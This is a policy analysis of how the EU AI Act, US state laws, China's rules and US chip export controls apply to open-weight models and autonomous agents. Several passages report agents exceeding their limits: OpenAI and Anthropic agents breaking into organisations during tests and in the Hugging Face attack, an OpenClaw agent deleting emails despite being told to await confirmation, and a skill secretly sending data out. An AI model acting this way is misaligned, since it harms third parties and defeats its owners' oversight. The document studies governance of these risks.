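The AI Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test. A model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much computing typically trains a model with about a billion weights, so most well-known language models qualify. A chess program does not qualify, no matter how much computing was used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

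The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering access through a programming interface counts as placing it on the market, and so does uploading the weights to a public site for direct download. A developer that uploads weights to such a site is the provider, not the site.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

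Developers of open-source models have fewer duties. If a developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open licence, it is exempt from the two documentation duties and doesn't have to appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The exemption for representatives is odd, since a foreign developer that gives its model away may be especially hard for regulators to contact.

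Many "open" models don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to seek separate permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 Thinking is a borderline case because it requires only attribution, which is allowed, but applies that requirement only to large companies. Developers may check users' identities for safety reasons without losing the exemption, provided they don't unfairly discriminate. US export law probably treats developers that vet downloads less favourably.

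### Above 10^25 FLOP

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption entirely. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training is finished. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then evaluate the model with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

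Ending the exemption here makes sense. Outsiders can learn a lot about how a model is built from its published weights, which is a good reason to require less paperwork. But publishing the weights doesn't make the model less dangerous, and it makes the model impossible to withdraw.

A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot cite the model's safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk. This is clearly right for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

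The Commission's method of counting computing leaves a gap. The total includes computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, but not the computing that trained a "parent" model used in distillation. A developer could distil a powerful model into one that inherits many of its abilities but stays below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the new model, but only after becoming aware of it.

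The Act also requires providers to keep reducing risks throughout a model's life, which a developer can hardly do for copies it doesn't control. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice, a guide to meeting these duties, acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on documentation, warnings to later users, and safeguards put in place before release.

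### When someone else changes the model

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. It admits that few modifications currently reach this level.

The test suits an ordinary business that adapts a model to its own records, because the business doesn't have to document a model it did not train. It works badly for safeguards, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing but can greatly increase the danger. The Commission could argue that the change in risk alone is enough to trigger the provider's duties, since computing is only an indicator. But its FAQ describes the exception specifically in terms of the one-third rule, so a person who strips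 the safeguards from a dangerous model and posts the result would have a good argument that those duties do not apply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to test models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

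The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The news site Arab48 (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them, including Chinese ones. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission has not named the companies. But the requests show that the Commission is trying to apply the Act to Chinese developers as well as American ones.

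*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would let the Commission wait for answers from a company that responds slowly, but it would do nothing about copies of a model that spread in the meantime.

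A harder test of the Act's reach is the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations during tests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what has changed since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites anonymous sources who say that formal proceedings are planned but could slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

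The Act is hard to apply here because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. This reading is very broad, and a court might well reject it, because a break-in is not obviously a way of supplying a model to European customers. However, some of the agents in that attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, the Act's duties for that model applied anyway.

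Even where the law is clear, the Commission depends heavily on what providers tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk asks the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing and test results. Open-weight models are easier to check because regulators can download them. The EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese ones on its own secure machines, without having negotiated special access with the developers, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). The Commission can therefore discover that such a model is dangerous without the developer's help, but it would still need the developer to produce a safer one.

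### American state laws and China's registration rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law exempts open-weight models.

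| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Placing a model on the EU market; risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | The Commission can order a withdrawal from the market |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
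| New York's RAISE Act | Similar thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Control content and use lawful training data; some services need a security assessment and registration | Officials can withhold registration and have foreign services blocked |

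The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute and California's is 10^26, and this difference determines whether the most capable open models are covered. The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 was trained with about twice the EU's threshold but only a fifth of California's. SB 53 therefore applied to none of the released Chinese models, including Kimi K3, and the RAISE Act would not have either. In effect, both laws mainly require large American companies to explain their practices.

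Other Californian laws also apply to much smaller models. AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, has no computing threshold. It requires developers to publish information about their training data, and it covers people who substantially change a system by fine-tuning it. A separate law, SB 942, requires large providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars sites that let Californians download such systems from knowingly offering ones that leave out the marks. This duty is modest, but it applies to hosting platforms, which the EU's model rules don't cover. More states may add their own requirements, and Illinois has taken up the subject with SB 315.

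China's registration rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Özcan and colleagues point out that the measures cover both open and closed models but focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on the particular dangers of advanced AI. The rules generally don't cover a developer that publishes weights without offering a service to the Chinese public, or a company that uses a model internally. China's proposed export thresholds are separate and apply to technology leaving the country.

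### One model in five places

Suppose a Canadian company trains an open-weight model called Osprey with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An Indian start-up fine-tunes it, removing most of its refusals, and posts the new version on a download site run from Singapore. People in the EU and California use both versions. (The example is invented, and it leaves out the domestic laws of Canada, India and Singapore.)

The Canadian company used five times as much computing as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it released Osprey as part of its business and let Europeans download it, it is a provider under EU law and has the full set of duties. It used only half the computing that would trigger California's SB 53, so in California it has to publish information about its training data but not a safety framework.

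The start-up would have to use more than a third of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10^25, to meet the Commission's rough test for becoming a provider. If it could not find out or estimate how much computing Osprey took, the threshold would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the start-up used 10^22, it would be far below both thresholds, even though its version is the more dangerous one.

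| Who | Under the EU AI Act | Under Californian law |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Must disclose training data; SB 53 does not apply |
| Indian start-up | Probably not a provider of the model | Probably must disclose training data, including its own |
| Singapore download site | Not a provider of the model | From 2027, may have to refuse systems that don't mark images, video or audio |
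| German bank that uses Osprey | Deployer, with duties that depend on the use | No duty under SB 53 |
| Person in Lisbon who runs Osprey at home for private use | No duty as a deployer | None |

The download site escapes the EU's model rules because the AI Act gives importers and distributors duties only for finished AI systems, not for general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The EU can still put pressure on intermediaries through other laws. When its ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, the Commission used its law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission could also question a large download site, but a small one in Singapore with no European business would have less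 reason to answer.

Now suppose the Canadian company goes bankrupt, the start-up's founders turn out to have used false names, and someone copies the altered weights to a private server. The EU's law still covers Osprey, but nobody is left to notify regulators, test the model or pay a fine. Regulators can still supervise the bank, because it is licensed and has an address. They can do little about the man in Lisbon unless he commits a crime and the police find him, and SB 53 gives California no power over a user there.

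Even lawful users can be difficult to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Regulators enforcing a law that relies on deployers would first have to identify them.

### Delays, exclusions and common standards

Developers of hosted models can respond to a strict law by delaying their launch where it applies. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, but kept it out of the EU and the UK until the end of February 2025. Such delays are fairly easy for developers, who can open or close access region by region. They are poor evidence of the AI Act's effects, though, because European privacy, copyright and competition laws can also cause them.

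A developer that publishes weights cannot control access by region in this way. It can exclude a region in the licence, but people there who ignore the licence can still get a working copy. Meta withheld the rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models from people living in the EU and companies based there. The licences for several of Tencent's Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea.

These exclusions have a legal effect even if they don't keep the model out of the EU. Suppose an American software company builds Osprey into a product and sells it in France. The Canadian developer would normally count as the model's provider. If the developer had clearly excluded the EU, the software company would be the provider instead, and would have to evaluate a systemic-risk model it did not train. The Commission's guidelines do not specify whether a sentence in a licence is enough to exclude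 the EU when Europeans can download the weights directly. If it is, a developer could escape the Act's most expensive duties just by adding that sentence.

Many companies have chosen to accept a common standard by signing the EU's code of practice. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign, PPC Land reported in 2025, but it still has to obey the EU's AI Act. The Commission warns that companies outside the code may get more requests for information. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including Meta, signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but that none of the main Chinese model developers did.

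### The strictest rules or the loosest?

Some people predict that developers will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. It is most likely when a company cannot cheaply make separate versions of a product, and training and testing a second large model is expensive. If a developer tests its model for biological risks to comply with EU rules, those tests also cover the same model when it is sold in Brazil. The same security measures also protect the model's weights wherever it is sold.

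The list of signatories is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these companies had safety policies before the EU's duties applied. That makes it hard to tell how much the Act changed. The prediction also fails for anything that developers can easily vary by country, such as launch dates, features and filters, so a European rule can delay a product in Europe without affecting users in the United States.

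The AI Act applies to any company that serves European customers, wherever the company is based, so the opposite prediction, that developers will move to wherever the law is loosest, seems mostly wrong for these companies. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would gain little unless it also gave up the European market. Withdrawing from a market is a more realistic way to avoid its rules, and regional licences let a developer formally withdraw while its model continues to circulate there.

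Customers can also switch developers. Huxiu reports that European businesses are increasingly using Chinese models and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into some of its software. Low prices, the ability to run a model locally, and the memory of Washington cutting off Fable overnight explain this shift better than a search for weak regulation, even though the Chinese developers have made fewer promises to Brussels.

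Neither prediction works well for open weights, because people in every country can get the same file whether the developer tests the model to European standards, excludes Europe in the licence, or ignores EU rules.

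## Who answers for an agent that anyone can run?

Whoever deploys an agent usually answers for it, if anyone can identify them. The EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly bind whoever supplies a model, so they have little effect on a person who connects a downloaded model to a bank account and leaves it running.

Two people could download the same weights and agent program and end up with agents that can do different amounts of harm. One lets her agent read her calendar, gives it a budget of five dollars and stops it after ten minutes. The other leaves his running for a month with his company's email, a payment card and permission to run any command, which is enough access to empty an account.

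A developer's own trials are a poor guide to what its model will do elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, which lost money. A second attempt, with better models and closer oversight, went much better in Anthropic's offices. When the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its own offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

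### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free agent program that became popular in early 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files, run commands, send email and browse the web. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* explains that users choose the model, either a hosted one such as Claude or a downloaded one that works offline. A provider can refuse the agent's requests only if the model is hosted.

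The program spread quickly. The security firm Bitsight found 679 copies exposed to the public internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* reports that another survey found exposed control panels at more than 42,000 internet addresses in 82 countries, many with full access to the system. Neither survey counted copies that their owners had set up properly. By April the project itself claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

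Some of OpenClaw's security failures came from the program and others from the people running it. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists flaws that let outsiders get past the login or plant malicious content in the program's logs. Many owners had also left their control panels open to the internet. Users can add "skills", packages of instructions and code often written by strangers. Cisco researchers tested one and found that it secretly sent data elsewhere.

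Even an expert can fail to stop an agent in time. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting, but it deleted hundreds of her emails. TechTarget reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Authorities mostly responded with warnings. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority advised against using OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data, and said that running a program locally does not make it secure. It also reminded organisations that it can fine them or suspend their data processing under EU privacy law. Thailand's cybersecurity agency also published a notice (ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, 2026), as did Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, according to CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies told staff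 not to install the program on office devices, although a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had just trained thousands of people to use it. Meta and other technology companies banned it internally.

These bans can work well inside an office, where an employer can inspect its computers and discipline its staff, but they don't affect someone who runs OpenClaw at home. Nobody needed permission to release the program, and nobody can recall it. OpenClaw's October release page, *v2026.10.1* (2026), announces more features, and the accompanying documentation covers user roles and how to write security policies, but a deployer can ignore that guidance. A reviewer in The Register complained that even version 2.0, released in August, did not switch on its sandbox by default.

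Australia wants to go further than warnings. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) says the government plans to make AI companies report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisation and the country's signals intelligence agency, and hoped to introduce the law by the end of the year. Such a law would have helped Hugging Face in July, but because the duty falls on AI companies, it would probably not apply to a private person whose agent went rogue.

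### Agents that meet other agents

An organisation may also have to deal with agents that belong to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, sorts these situations into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents share.

| Tier | Example | Why one side trusts the other | What an organisation can control | New problems |
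|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's agents process claims together | It runs both agents | Every agent and the systems they use | Errors that spread from agent to agent |
| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade in one marketplace | Both accepted the same rules | Its own agents; the shared rules cover the rest | Conflicting interests, and agents whose workings are hidden |
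| Open environments | An agent deals with strangers on the internet | It has verified them, or it doesn't trust them | Its own agents, and whom they deal with | Unknown owners, and group behaviour that nobody planned |

The insurer in the top row can stop everything at once. In the marketplace, an insurer can withdraw its own agent, but only the operator can expel a competitor's. The open internet has no operator who can do this.

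Most organisations are still in the first tier. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of the business. The move to a higher tier does not seem to be entirely the organisation's own decision, though Reid and colleagues treat it as one. They also report that consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of customer services, so an insurer that built a chatbot to talk to people may already be dealing with somebody's OpenClaw agent.

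Some problems can't be solved by any single organisation. An insurer can't tell who is behind an unknown agent unless others adopt a common way to identify agents, and it can't test its own agent against every agent it might meet. If a chain of agents from four companies causes a loss, each company has only part of the record, and sometimes no single agent did anything wrong. Agents also act faster than people can review their work, and thousands of copies of one agent can share a flaw and fail together. Reid and colleagues conclude that protection in the open tier has to come from shared standards and public infrastructure.

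The framework is useful for organisations that want to behave well. But Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and they don't examine failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. The hardest case for outsiders is a deployer who never agreed to any rules.

### Identifying an agent and recording its actions

Alan Chan and colleagues set out much of the current thinking in two papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argued that agents need shared external systems, much as the web needs a standard for secure connections. Other proposals add registration, permission for consequential actions, and the power to cut an agent off.

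An agent identifier is a label that an agent shows when it contacts a service. It can work like a car's number plate, which lets the police find the owner without showing the owner's name to every passer-by. Somebody has to check who the owner is, and the label needs a digital signature so that other agents can't copy it. Current technical standards don't go this far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) examines the two main protocols, one for connecting agents to tools and one for connecting them to each other. Neither protocol lets an agent prove that it has the abilities it declares, and neither passes on the limits set by an agent's owner when that agent gives work to another.

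A deployer can leave out the identifier, and the agent may then look like a person using a browser. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent in this way. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the user's rights. A website could turn away every visitor without an identifier, but human visitors would then have to give up some privacy to prove they are human. An identifier can also lead to the wrong person if an agent uses someone else's account, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

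Activity logs show what an agent did and, if the deployer designs them well, why. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a government office where several agents handle complaints. One agent receives an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. It looks like an official's order, but it came from an attachment and reached the agent through other agents' summaries. The log they propose records, for every handoff, which agent asked, which powers it requested and received, and where the instruction came from. A reviewer could then trace the refund to the attachment without reading everything the agents wrote.

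An uncooperative deployer can switch off, delete or rewrite these logs, but it can't rewrite the records kept by the banks and websites the agent used, or by the model's provider if the model was hosted. Investigators would still have a fairly good account of the agent's actions, but they might never learn whether the deployer ordered them.

### Permission, registration and cutting an agent off

A deployer can require an agent to ask for approval before it does anything consequential. Darapaneni and colleagues would let the agent take reversible actions within a budget, but would require a person to review irreversible ones, such as making a payment or deleting a record. They warn that an action a computer can undo may still have lasting effects. For example, someone may read an email before the sender recalls it. Too many approval requests also make review ineffective, because a tired reviewer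 will approve anything.

Yue's experience suggests that telling the model to wait is not enough. The check has to be in software that the model can't override. But the deployer controls that software and can remove the check if the requests become annoying. The service the agent is using can still require its own check. For instance, a bank can ask the account holder to confirm a transfer on a phone, which works as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

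Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a vote on whether an agent may run at all. People who benefit from the agent and people it harms would contribute to opposite sides, using a special currency. Each side's support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. A single opponent who contributes 36 units has support of only 36. The supporters win although they contributed less in total, because the formula rewards the number of people on a side. The agent would then receive a licence for a limited amount of computing, which expires unless the voters renew it.

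Chandra and colleagues exclude from their proposal any agent that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they have no solution for an agent that manipulates its voters. They also accept that a commercial deployer might not hand this power to outsiders unless a regulator required it. The licence could restrain an unwilling deployer only if the deployer's chips would not work without it.

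Registration means recording an agent's owner, version and permissions before anyone uses it. This is useful inside a company, which can't shut down an agent it doesn't know about. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Microsoft study in which 71% of UK employees admitted using unapproved AI tools at work. A public register would be much harder to run. If OpenClaw really has three million users, registering all their agents would leave officials with a huge number of entries for low-risk tasks such as managing calendars. A register limited to agents that trade shares or move large sums would be more sensible. Unless banks and exchanges refused to deal with unregistered agents, a deployer who ignored the register would face consequences only if someone found the agent.

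The companies an agent relies on can also cut it off without the deployer's help. A bank can freeze the card, an email company can cancel the agent's access, a website can close its account, and a cloud company can shut down its server. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such companies could help extend oversight to agents that people run themselves. Cutting off access is the best available method against a deployer who refuses everything else, because an agent that can't log in or pay for anything does much less damage.

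Each company can cut an agent off only from its own service, so an agent that loses one account can open another elsewhere. No cloud company can shut down an agent that runs on a home computer, and a foreign bank may have no duty to act on a stranger's complaint. If a bank wrongly decided that a small business's purchasing agent was criminal, the business might be unable to pay its suppliers, so it would need a quick way to appeal.

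### What the law requires now

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but many aren't "high-risk". Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. The high-risk category includes safety components of regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the justice system. An agent that sorts an inbox isn't high-risk. If the deployer uses the same agent to rank job applicants, it probably becomes high-risk, and the deployer may take on a provider's duties. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

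The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. That probably leaves OpenClaw's developers with few duties.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize a more basic assumption in the Act, that the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each know enough to carry out the share of responsibility it gives them. With agents, the model's provider doesn't know which tools a deployer will connect, and the deployer knows little about how the model behaves under pressure. The Act's rules on human oversight also suit agents poorly, because people buy agents to avoid having to watch them.

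Other legal systems don't fill the gap. Darapaneni and colleagues scored six sets of rules from 0, if nothing in them applies, to 3, if they impose a specific and enforceable duty. One score covers the agent and the authority its owner gives it, and another covers the agent's actions.

| Rules | Agent and its authority | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0: no provision | 1: a stop control and general duties on deployers |
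| India's data protection law | 0: no provision | 0: no provision |
| China's AI rules | 0: a policy framework mentions agents | 1: liability of the service's provider |
| US federal and state law | 0: only a rule on contracts made by electronic agents | 1: controls on automated trading |
| US standards institute's risk framework (voluntary) | 1: a brief mention | 1: general guidance on deployment |
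| International standard ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | 1: autonomy is a factor in assessing risk | 1: general management of AI |

They found no rule anywhere that requires authorisation for each action. The scores are their own judgements, which they invite readers to change, but only a very different reading of these laws would reverse the result. China's proposed export limits on agents would not fill the gap either, because they concern technology leaving the country.

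A deployer can now give an agent full power to make payments, delete data or access other people's systems without breaking any rule specific to agents, and the law applies mainly after something goes wrong. That gap matters for actions like these, although a duty to authorise every action would be absurd for an agent that moves calendar entries.

### A claim from one country to another

Suppose a company in Bengaluru sells Indian shops an agent that buys wholesale goods. It combined a Chinese developer's open-weight model with a free agent program, and it runs the agent on a server rented from a cloud company in Singapore. A shop owner in Pune asks the agent to get the lowest price on bicycle parts. The agent finds a leaked password for a Dutch wholesaler's ordering system, logs in, tries to change a price and corrupts the database. The wholesaler closes for six days and loses €300,000.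 (The case is invented.)

The wholesaler first has to find out who ran the agent. The wholesaler's records show only an internet address belonging to the cloud company, which may refuse to name its customer without a court order in Singapore. Once it has a name, the wholesaler can probably sue in the Netherlands, because the damage happened there. Under EU rules, the Dutch court would normally apply Dutch law.

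The strongest claim is against the Bengaluru company that deployed the agent. It let the agent use any password it found and required no approval before the agent entered someone else's system. The company could reply that nobody told the agent to break in. In their discussion of Indian law, Darapaneni and colleagues compare this defense to the case of an employer who is not liable for a fraud an employee committed outside the job. They think the defense would probably fail for a deployer that could configure the agent and shut it down, since a court is likely to treat the agent as the deployer's instrument. But they know of no court that has ruled on an agent's act as such.

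No law required approval for each action, so the wholesaler has to show that a careful company would have set tighter limits. The agent's logs would be the best evidence, and the Bengaluru company has them.

A claim against the user, the shop owner in Pune, would probably fail because he asked for something ordinary and had no say over the agent's permissions. The claim would be much stronger if he had told the agent to break in. If he had installed OpenClaw himself and chosen its permissions, he would be the deployer.

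A new EU directive on product liability doesn't help the wholesaler claim against the Chinese developer, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. If the maker withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But if the Bengaluru company had sold its agent in Europe and the agent had wiped a customer's family photos, that customer could have claimed against the company, even if the fault lay in a free component.

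The wholesaler would therefore have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer would answer that it published a general model and that someone else connected it to the internet without limits. This is a good defence unless the developer's own tests had shown that the model breaks into systems when a task is difficult, and it published the weights without a warning. The programmers who wrote the agent program could make a similar argument, though unsafe default settings would weaken it. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but these disclaimers don't bind the wholesaler, which never accepted the licences. They may well prevent the Bengaluru company from making the developer or the programmers reimburse it.

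The download site that hosted the weights is an unlikely defendant. EU law generally protects hosts from liability for users' files until they know that a file is illegal, and a general-purpose model usually isn't. The cloud company could also say that it didn't know about the agent. That defence would be weaker if the wholesaler had reported the attack on the first morning and the company had left the server running all week.

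If the wholesaler wins against the Bengaluru company, it still has to collect the money. India doesn't directly enforce Dutch judgments, so the wholesaler would need to bring a new case there based on the judgment. A small software company may not have €300,000 by then. Chandra and colleagues would have deployers put up a bond in advance and forfeit it if the agent causes harm. That would make deployers more careful, but it would compensate the wholesaler only if the forfeited money went to victims.

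## Can control of computing power replace control of models?

Control of computing power can replace some control of models. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can limit who trains the next powerful model, even if the developer is abroad and plans to publish the weights. It has very little power over people who run a model that is already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The United States extended its chip controls to rented computing in November 2026, but the new rule has the same limitation.

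### Why chips are easier to control than files

Advanced chips are much harder to make than weight files are to copy. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of those, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. A government with influence over these three companies can influence most of the world's supply of these chips.

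Chips also have to be shipped and housed. A server with eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about ten kilowatts, so a large cluster needs trucks, a building and a substantial power connection. This makes clusters fairly easy to find, whereas nobody could list the places that hold a copy of Kimi K3. Epoch AI tracks overseas computing at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* found that about 94% of it was at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

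It is also possible to estimate the largest training run a cluster could complete:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The main advantage of setting thresholds in FLOP is that a regulator can calculate how much computing a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The disadvantage is that FLOP measures the computing effort that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

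### Four kinds of control

Governments can apply controls when someone buys chips, when someone rents them, and when someone uses them for a very large training run.

| Control | Who carries it out | What it can reveal or limit | US position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | Chip makers and exporters | Where chips go | Required for about 45 countries, and for Chinese companies anywhere |
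| Customer checks | Data centres | Who rents the chips, and who owns the renter | Expected of foreign data centres that buy advanced American chips |
| Limit on remote access | Exporters and data centres | How much computing a restricted customer gets | In force since 19 November |
| Report of a large training run | Developers or cloud companies | What the chips are doing | No general federal duty |

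The number of countries in the top row comes from The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), which counted about 40 before the November rule added five.

A licence requirement can allow sales under certain conditions. In January 2026 the US began considering licences for sales to China of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product at half of what its maker sells for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen anyone who wants to use the chips remotely.

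Reporting is the least developed of the four. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires notification at 10^25. A cloud company could help check such reports without reading the customer's data, because a training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand from ordinary users rises and falls during the day. But the company could not tell from this pattern alone whether the customer was training a model to design medicines or to break into computers.

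### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American chips freely since 2022, but many rented them in other countries. The new rule is meant to stop these rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

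The rule measures computing in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them would exceed the threshold, and so would five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems.

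A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or any of about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a restricted company or provide models to one.

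An operator can't avoid the trigger by dividing the chips between two buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally.

Chip suppliers have to know who their customers' customers are. A supplier selling to a data centre should obtain details of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether a restricted person directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This presumption is sensible because a supplier could otherwise stay within the law by asking nothing.

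The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the trigger, it needs permission for the change. Operators that already provide restricted companies with computing above the trigger have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities.

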